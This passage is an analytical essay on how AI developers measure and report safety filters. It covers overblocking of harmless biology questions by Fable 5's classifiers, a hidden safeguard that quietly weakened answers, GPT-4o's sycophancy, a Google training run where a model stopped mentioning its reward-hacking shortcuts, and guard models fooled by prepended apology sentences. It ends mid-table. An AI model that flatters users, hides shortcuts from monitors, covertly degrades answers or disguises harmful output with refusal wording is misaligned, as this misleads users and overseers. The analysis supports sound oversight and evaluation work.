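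For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted many more false positives. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a practice it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that gets just past the filter is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to the system card, Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner.

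### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic announced that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. In the same announcement, it acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests.

The 5% is the share of all sessions that were flagged, correctly or not, so it is not a false positive rate. Most of those sessions probably had nothing to do with hacking or biology. Suppose 4% of sessions involve biology or chemistry and all of those fall back, along with 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 4.5%, which fits the advertised figure, but a biologist would hit a fallback in every working session. The figure appeared on launch day, so it must have come from testing and early access rather than from public use.

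Specialists saw far higher rates. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

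*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report, describes a small test of how often Fable 5's filters wrongly block questions that students might ask. It used MMLU, a common set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, with a separate run of Claude Code for each question, and asked for only the letter of the answer. The filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

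| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The report lists its data and code, and the tester counted blocks automatically from error messages, which left little room for judgement. But the report is unsigned and describes one configuration at one moment. The overall block rate of 36% also depends on which subjects the tester chose.

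The report highlights that the filters blocked more questions on high-school biology than on virology, the subject they were presumably meant for. That gap is only four questions and could be chance. The broader pattern is much too large to be chance. The tester called it a misfire, but Anthropic had done it on purpose and had announced that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back for the time being.

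At launch, Anthropic also published some evidence about misses, though only for hacking. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't tell how high the true rate of compliance could be. Outside hackers whom Anthropic paid to attack the filters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

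The 5% figure described filters that Anthropic had already built, and there is no sign that the company tuned them to reach it. If Anthropic had cared most about this number, it would have launched with a narrower biology filter. Anthropic didn't give the figure that biologists and security researchers needed, which was the share of harmless requests in their own field that the filters flagged.

### The filter that users couldn't see

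Anthropic also built a safeguard into Fable 5 against people developing their own advanced AI models. According to page 13 of the original system card, Anthropic intended Fable 5 to keep answering when it detected such work, but less usefully and without notifying the user. The methods, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote.

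Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might not have matching safeguards. To reassure everyone else, it estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The 0.03% figure was the most flattering in the launch, but it measured the share of traffic the safeguard would affect, not how often it would be wrong. If half of the affected users had been students rather than rivals, the figure would have been the same. Unlike with most filters, users who got a weakened answer by mistake would have had no way of knowing and so no reason to complain, which would have made false positives as hard to detect as misses.

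The secrecy caused an outcry within hours. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* adds that critics feared the restrictions would hinder academic research.

The next day, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible, with requests it flagged falling back to Opus 4.8 like other flagged requests. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction altogether.

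The new version may protect less well, because a rival now learns at once that a filter has caught a request and can try rewording it. But no published figure caused the reversal. The critics objected to being deceived, and the 0.03% estimate was irrelevant to that objection.

### Over 99% of one technique

Two days later, on 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to point out weaknesses in software despite its filters, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

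The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic announced that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these false positives.

The missing false positive rate matters a great deal, because the advertised 99% would be the same whether the new classifier flagged few harmless requests or many. Suppose programmers send a million coding requests, of which 100 use the reported technique, and the classifier blocks 99 of those. If it also flags an extra 0.1% of the harmless requests, it adds about 1,000 false positives, or about ten for each request it correctly blocks. If it flags an extra 1%, it adds about 10,000, or about a hundred for each.

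The 99% catch rate applies only to this particular technique, which Anthropic trained the classifier to catch. It gives little indication of how well the filters would catch a technique nobody has reported yet.

Anthropic said the gap wasn't dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, could identify the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. If Anthropic is right, programmers got more false positives and very little extra safety.

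Anthropic seems to have seen the difficulty, because in the same announcement it proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Neither a block rate for a single technique nor a plain count of false positives reflects severity.

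The export controls explain the new classifier far better than a wish to advertise a number does. Anthropic could measure the 99% only after training the classifier, and it used the figure to show that it had fixed the problem. In this case Anthropic gave a figure for what the classifier caught but none for its false positives, whereas Meta stressed its mistakes and said much less about what its filters missed.

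### The rewritten biology filter

In August Anthropic loosened its biology filter, which had caused the most trouble. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Users should now get Fable's own answers to most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and health professionals should get more help with clinical work.

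The filters still send requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a fallback model, now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic made the change by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, producing new training examples from the revised rules, and retraining the classifier. It then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. It did not publish a miss rate for either version.

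Without a miss rate, the 85% could come from a much better filter or just a looser one. Suppose the launch filter sent 10,000 biology requests to the older model, including all 50 harmful ones.

| | Launch filter | New filter, if more accurate | New filter, if merely looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,950 | 1,450 | 1,475 |
| Harmful requests caught | 50 | 50 | 25 |
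| Miss rate | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both new filters cut fallbacks by 85%. Harmful requests are so rare that a company could let half of them through without visibly changing the headline figure.

Anthropic's account of the work favours the first possibility. Rewriting the rules and retraining on new examples is how a developer would repair a filter, and it takes much longer than raising a threshold. The launch filter also had plenty of room for improvement, because it was so broad that it blocked harmless questions, such as those about giraffes, which could be allowed without adding any risk.

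But Anthropic also shrank the safety margin. In June it had explained that a larger margin meant fewer missed harmful requests, so a smaller one means more, unless the classifier has become enough better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones to compensate. Anthropic says the classifier did improve, but only a comparison of miss rates could show whether it improved enough.

Outsiders could easily check half of the claim by running the same 120 exam questions through the new filter. Checking the other half would require a set of dangerous biology requests and someone qualified to judge the answers, and publishing those requests could do harm. Anthropic could still publish the miss rate without the requests.

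The definition of a false positive also affects how good the update looks. Anthropic counts a flag as false only if the request falls outside the subjects the filter is meant to cover. A vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus falls within those subjects, so Anthropic would count that fallback as correct. Anthropic may be right to block the question, because the classifier can't identify who is asking, and wrongly allowing a virology request could be catastrophic.

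The 85% figure may not have driven the change. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, but it set no numerical target, and it measured the 85% after it had rebuilt the classifier. Two months of user frustration and the business of doctors and students are enough to explain the update.

### How OpenAI handles the same problem

OpenAI uses a similar system in its coding agent, Codex. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, April 2026), if a classifier detects signs of hacking, Codex sends the whole request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. Codex displays a notice when this happens.

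OpenAI treats repeated flags differently. If a user triggers the filter several times, OpenAI may send all of that person's requests to the older model until they clear the flags or the restriction ends. This makes sense against an attacker who keeps rewording the same request. But the users it wrongly restricts are often people who protect others from hackers, because their work testing software for weaknesses repeatedly triggers the filter.

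Flagged users can apply to have the flags cleared through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI launched in February 2026 alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic runs comparable programmes for security and biology. Vetting people reduces false positives among approved users without weakening the filter for everyone else. It also makes safety depend partly on the vetting instead of the classifier, so a company's miss rate should include harmful requests from people it approved by mistake.

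OpenAI is vaguer than Anthropic about how many requests its filters affect. In its guidance for developers, which covers different safeguards from those in Codex, OpenAI warns that the filters may occasionally flag legitimate security work and says it expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic", which is too vague to hold the company to. Vaughan found dozens of complaints about false positives on the website where Codex's developers track problems, but calculating a rate would require the number of harmless requests.

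In July, Vaughan (2026) described a wave of false positives in Codex that led to an emergency rollback within four days. One developer's blog is weak evidence of OpenAI's reasoning, but if the account is right, complaints were enough to make the company reverse course quickly when it had no precise public figure to protect.

### A release that waited for better filters

Later versions of Fable kept the same arrangement. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current version, the filters still send many questions about security and biology to less capable models, and professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards.

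On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches.

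Amodei announced another delay in the same essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. This training delay is separate from the release pause, which concerns the filters around a finished model.

The pause reverses Anthropic's choice in June, when it launched Fable 5 early with an overly broad biology filter that hindered harmless users, rather than wait weeks or months for a better one. By November it was no longer willing to release more capable models with the filters it had, which is the opposite of switching off a check to improve a metric.

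Anthropic had other reasons to publicise its restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the principles it wants to see in law. AI safety researchers had also criticised the company heavily that month, and its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. The concern about the classifiers may still have been sincere, since delaying a product costs money.

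No published figure seems to have prompted the pause. Amodei gave none in his statement about it, and he didn't specify whether the classifiers missed too many harmful requests, flagged too many harmless ones, or both. When Anthropic resumes general releases, outsiders will need both error rates from before and after the pause to tell whether the filters improved enough to meet the standard or Anthropic lowered it.

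## Have good test results displaced other safety checks on AI models?

Before a developer releases a model, it usually runs automated tests and asks people to try the model out. The results can conflict, as they did in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The automated test results looked good, but some of the company's testers thought something was wrong. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it four days later.

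### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had gone through:

1. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality. The results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour.
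2. Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.
3. Safety tests looked mainly for help that the model might give to malicious users. A bad result on these could block a launch, whereas OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
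4. A small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

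The user trial was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it also measured these ratings, among other things, in such trials. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up will probably earn one in a trial too, whether by helping people or by flattering them. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

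OpenAI had some reason to launch the update despite the testers' unease. Testers sometimes feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and the company doesn't disclose how often this had happened. If they dislike half of all updates, scrapping every one they dislike would waste a lot of good work. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a week to find out what was bothering them, which would have been a much smaller loss than scrapping the update.

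After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with things like deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, would give hands-on testing more weight, and might let volunteers try some updates early. It published these plans within a week of the withdrawal, so they don't show what it did later.

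OpenAI's account directly links good figures to a decision to overrule reviewers, which is better evidence of motive than in most of the earlier cases. The figures were internal, though, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of advertising. OpenAI also didn't switch off the testers' check, but gave their doubts less weight than the ratings.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to spot misbehaviour such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the grader's tests and does nothing else.

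Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

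If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, the figures work out like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

By this count, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer shortcuts, while the measure based on wording fell 61%. A developer who tracked the wording would have reported a large improvement even though shortcuts became more common and unmentioned ones quadrupled.

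The wording improved because a model can avoid such a penalty by no longer writing about its shortcuts, even if it still takes them. Training favours this over giving up the shortcuts because the model keeps the reward they earn. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Both were single runs, and the penalised one was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

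Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes a general version of this rule from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should train a model on its final output and never on its method or the technique they use to inspect that method. Otherwise the model learns to defeat the inspection.

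Following the rule doesn't make the reasoning a complete record. Even at the start of Google's run, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is still better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

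Google was not trying to improve the figure, and it published the part of the result that looked bad. But any developer that advertised how rarely its monitors catch a model planning to cheat could improve that number by training on the model's reasoning, without switching off the monitors.

### Guard models fooled by an apology

A guard model checks whether the request or the answer in a conversation with an AI model is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that many guard models are more likely to classify an answer as safe when it contains the wording of a refusal.

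Guards probably learn this habit from their training data. WildGuardMix, a widely used collection of examples, contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. Half are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In a second collection, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such examples can score well by detecting apologies.

To test this, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers from a standard test and added a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the beginning of each. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." Then they counted how many of the 282 answers a guard had correctly called harmful but passed after at least one of the three additions. The F1 score in the table, a common headline figure, combines precision and recall on the original answers.

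| Guard | F1 score | Fooled by a refusal sentence | Fooled by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 75.9% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 78.4% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 79.3% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 74.0% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 73.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The first three guards were trained on the two lopsided collections. The last two were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2's makers had added 5,200 safe answers of more varied kinds, such as ones that explain the danger or offer other help. A buyer who compared F1 scores would choose one of the first three, which are all easier to fool.

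WildGuard flagged 67% of the harmful answers. Opening each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" changed its verdict to "unharmful" on 38% of all the harmful answers. That leaves about 30% flagged, unless the apology also led WildGuard to flag some answers it had missed before. The shorter "I cannot" changed the verdict only 5% of the time, so WildGuard seems to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to single words.

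The problem also appeared in guards whose training data is unknown. Feng and colleagues tested nine guards in all. In another test, a small version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 passed 39% of the harmful answers when a refusal came at the end. The researchers partly fixed the problem by suppressing a small set of components inside each guard. Across seven guards, this cut the average share of harmful answers that a refusal at the start could disguise from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

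The researchers inserted the sentences themselves, so the results don't show how often real models apologise and then give a harmful answer. But an attacker could ask a model to do that. If a developer used such a guard to score a safety test, a model that had only learned to apologise first would get a higher pass rate.

Some scores reward a model that makes no judgement at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test that asks a model whether records of AI agents at work are unsafe. Its headline figure is also F1. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *π*, so

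F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. A measure that averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give 0.5 for labelling every record unsafe, the same as for guessing.

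### Safetywashing

A model's safety score can also improve because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting gains in ability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a general ability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' rankings on ability and on each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

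| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
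| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three benchmarks measured ability about as well as tests made for that purpose. A company could train a larger model, get a better TruthfulQA score and advertise it as safety work. The larger model would repeat fewer misconceptions, but nobody could tell from the score whether the company had done anything else to make it safe. In the last row, more capable models were more sycophantic, so OpenAI couldn't have expected general improvements to fix GPT-4o's sycophancy, which it wasn't testing for.

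The models in that study are now old, and later work complicates its conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that the link with ability depends on how one scores a benchmark. On R-Judge, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model cleared correlated at only 0.16, although that correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tried. Ren and colleagues had seen something similar in tests of whether models are appropriately confident. One common measure correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (95.5%), while another had only a weak correlation (20.1%).

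Safety benchmarks also give conflicting rankings of models. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But it was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge, correctly identifying only 4% of them. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between a model that refuses a harmful task and one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found similar conflicts across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability mostly ranked models alike, but tests with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often didn't. This may not be a defect, since "bias" covers several different things, but it lets a developer choose the benchmark on which its model looks best.

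Most safety benchmarks would also be poor at detecting behaviour that develops over a long conversation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of those it reviewed rely on single exchanges. In its first statement, OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in its own process, saying it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### When should a developer retire a safety test?

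A test stops being useful for comparing models once nearly all of them pass it. Suppose a test consists of 200 harmful requests. A model that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 has an 82% chance of a perfect score, and a model that complies with five in 1,000 still has a 37% chance. Test questions also leak into training data over time, which can raise scores without making a model safer. Dropping the test frees staff to build a harder one.

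But an easy test can still detect a serious decline in safety. If an update made a model comply with one harmful request in ten, those 200 requests would almost certainly reveal it. The GPT-4o update shows that a model can get noticeably worse in a single release. An old automated test costs little to run, so a developer can stop using it to compare models and still run it before each launch.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, a perfect score is a warning to the developer. The test can no longer show how far the model's ability goes, and dropping it without a harder replacement would remove a check when the developer has most reason to want one.

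Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field has no established norms for when to retire or revise a benchmark. Software makers publish version numbers and warn users when a product is out of date, but researchers keep citing old benchmarks without such warnings. Li and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, and asked mainly about tests whose subject had changed, such as hate speech that takes new forms. They did not count how many safety evaluations developers had dropped because scores had reached the ceiling. A company could truthfully give that reason whether it had moved to a harder test or simply stopped testing, so the reason alone wouldn't show whether the decision was sound.

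The interviews contain some evidence against the idea that advertised scores displace other checks. The participants who worked in industry said they didn't use published benchmarks for their safety decisions. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One participant thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". If these accounts are typical, a published pass rate may mislead customers without much influencing what the company checks. But five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media can't establish that the accounts are typical, and outsiders rarely see the internal tests.

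Some developers publish several kinds of check together. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on fixed tests and outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another section covers whether the model recognises when it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which would make the results of even a well-designed test of dangerous abilities falsely reassuring.

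## Which reporting rules would protect the checks?

A reporting rule can protect a check only if removing the check makes some figure worse and the company has to publish that figure. In the filter example, false positives fell and precision and accuracy rose when the company switched off check C, so a rule requiring only those three figures would not have protected it. Google published several kinds of test together in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, but a company can do the same and still leave out the result that got worse.

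### Seven rules

A company can weaken a check by switching it off, raising its threshold, narrowing its scope, delaying its action, leaving the decision to a person or hiding its output. A complete and accurate log of changes would show all six kinds of change. The other rules help when the log is incomplete or when readers need to know how much a change matters.

1. Publish the miss rate beside the false positive rate, both at the settings customers get. This exposes a raised threshold, which more than tripled the example filter's miss rate. Using customers' settings also stops a vendor from submitting a special version for the test, as Qihoo did.
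2. Sample unflagged items from all traffic and have people label them. This exposes a narrowed scope, because the company can no longer count only the traffic it still checks. The sample should also include flagged items on which nobody acted in time. Otherwise a delay, an unread queue or a hidden alert would leave the miss rate unchanged.
3. Weight misses by severity, or at least list them by kind of harm. This exposes the removal of a check for a rare but serious harm.
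4. Keep a fixed test set and run every version of the filter on it. A filter with a higher threshold or a missing check will catch fewer of the same items. Such a set would also have shown whether Meta's filters had changed in the quarter when it retrained its reviewers.
5. Log every check disabled and every threshold moved, with the date and what the check had been catching. Meta disclosed in 2025 that it had turned systems off, but a log would also have named them. To cover the subtler methods, the log needs to include changes to a check's scope, its delays and who receives its alerts.
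6. Set the criteria for removing a check in advance. This doesn't detect a change, but it exposes a reason that the company invented afterwards. Google's limit of 10% "Not useful" clicks is a criterion of this kind.
7. Have outsiders verify the figures. They can find a change that the company left out of its log, or misses that it labelled as harmless.

### The report on check C

Suppose again that checks A and B catch spam, that C catches credible threats of violence, and that one threat matters as much as 50 pieces of spam. Of the 1,000 harmful items a day, 100 are threats and 900 are spam. With all three checks running, the filter misses 20 threats and 100 pieces of spam. The company also keeps a fixed test set of 500 threats and 500 spam messages. After it removes C, it would have to publish something like this:

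| Line in the report | With check C | Without check C |
|---|---|---|
| False positives a day | 520 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 0.052% | 0.012% |
| Precision | 62.9% | 87.0% |
| Miss rate, all harmful items | 12% | 20% |
| Miss rate, spam | 11% | 11% |
| Miss rate, threats | 20% | 100% |
| Missed harm, weighted by severity | 19% | 86% |
| Fixed test set: spam caught | 444 of 500 | 444 of 500 |
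| Fixed test set: threats caught | 400 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

The miss rate for threats shows the loss most clearly. The overall miss rate also gets worse, but a rise from 12% to 20% looks small beside a 77% drop in false positives, and it doesn't show that the filter has stopped checking for threats. The weighted line depends on how heavily the company counts a threat, and the company could choose a weight that makes the loss look smaller. If it counted a threat as equal to only five pieces of spam, the line would rise from 14% to 43%.

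The log would also record that the company disabled C on 3 March, that each day C had been catching about 80 threats and wrongly flagging 400 items, and that its precision had fallen below the 20% minimum the company set in January. A critic might argue that 20% is too strict for a check that stops one threat for every five harmless items it blocks. Because the company published the minimum in January, the critic could have made that argument before the company disabled C.

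The company would have to estimate these miss rates from samples. If it labelled 100,000 unflagged items before the change and 100,000 after, it would expect to find about 12 misses in the first sample and about 20 in the second. The 95% ranges for those counts are roughly 6 to 21 and 12 to 31, which overlap so much that the company could truthfully report no statistically significant change. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise, it would need about 390,000 labels in each period, which would take about 1,100 hours per period at ten seconds a label.

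It would take much less work to keep C running without letting it block anything, and to label what it flags. C flags 480 items a day, so labelling one day's flags would reveal about 80 threats getting through. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the same procedure for new tools. Before a full launch, Meta only logs what the tool would have done, and human reviewers assess the results. A rule could require the same logging and review for some weeks after a check is switched off. This method finds only the harm that C would have caught, so the company would still need a sample to find the rest.

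### What do existing rules require?

The Facebook report shows how far the EU's Digital Services Act is from this in practice. It covers the first half of 2025, when Meta was turning off filters. Meta's indicator of accuracy is the share of automated actions it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For unpaid content on Facebook, the share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English. It was above 4.1% in all 24 languages, probably because the overall figure also includes actions against accounts. Meta automatically closed over 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months.

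Meta cautions that some reversals don't correct an error and that it never reverses some errors. The share of removals reversed would also improve if a company switched off a check like C. If users of the example filter got three in ten wrongful removals reversed, that share would fall from 11% to 4%.

The closest thing to a count of misses comes from people who reported a post and complained when Meta left it up. They made 1.94 million complaints about unpaid content, and Meta then removed 190,252 items, about one for every ten complaints. This count leaves out misses that nobody reported and misses where the person who reported the post didn't complain about Meta's decision.

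The report breaks removals down by kind of harm. Meta's systems made 99% of the spam removals automatically, but only 11% of the removals for violence and incitement. A steep fall in the automatic count from one report to the next might mean that Meta had switched off a filter or that there were fewer violations. The section on accuracy doesn't name any tool that Meta retired in those months.

It also says that Meta tracks how often a running tool acts, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. Meta may investigate abnormal numbers and may retire a tool that is clearly broken. If a filter stopped acting altogether, the first number would fall to zero. But appeals reveal only false positives. Common EU templates have applied to data collected since July 2025. They make platforms easier to compare, but a reversal rate still doesn't measure how much a tool misses.

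California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the developers of the most capable AI models. The laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar apart from the audits that Illinois requires, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one template. The laws do not cover filters for spam or ordinary hate speech.

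According to a summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must also produce a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. This rule might not cover a weakened filter, because a developer could argue that changing a filter doesn't modify the model. Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times without changing the model.

The published framework is more promising. If a developer commits in the framework to running a certain classifier, or to keeping the classifier's miss rate below a limit, it can't switch the classifier off without breaking the commitment or rewriting the framework. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. But a developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can weaken them without changing the framework.

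Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026) describes this as a compliance audit and puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. The duty to have a framework also starts in the later of the law's two phases, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Cooley (2026) sees the audits as part of a shift from self-disclosure to independent verification. An auditor can find that a developer switched off a filter it had promised to run, but can hardly fault the developer for exceeding a miss rate if the framework doesn't mention one.

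Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI report on a model's most serious risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. They update the report if their grounds for calling the risk acceptable have weakened materially. A badly weakened safeguard should therefore trigger an update, though the public may never read that update.

Medicine has the most complete rule about reporting error rates. Under STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should publish a table of test results against patients' true condition, from which anyone can calculate the false positive rate and the miss rate. They should also report whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results. But STARD applies only to published studies, so it doesn't require a hospital to report that it has stopped using a test.

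| Rule | Must both error rates appear? | Must a company disclose a weakened check? |
|---|---|---|
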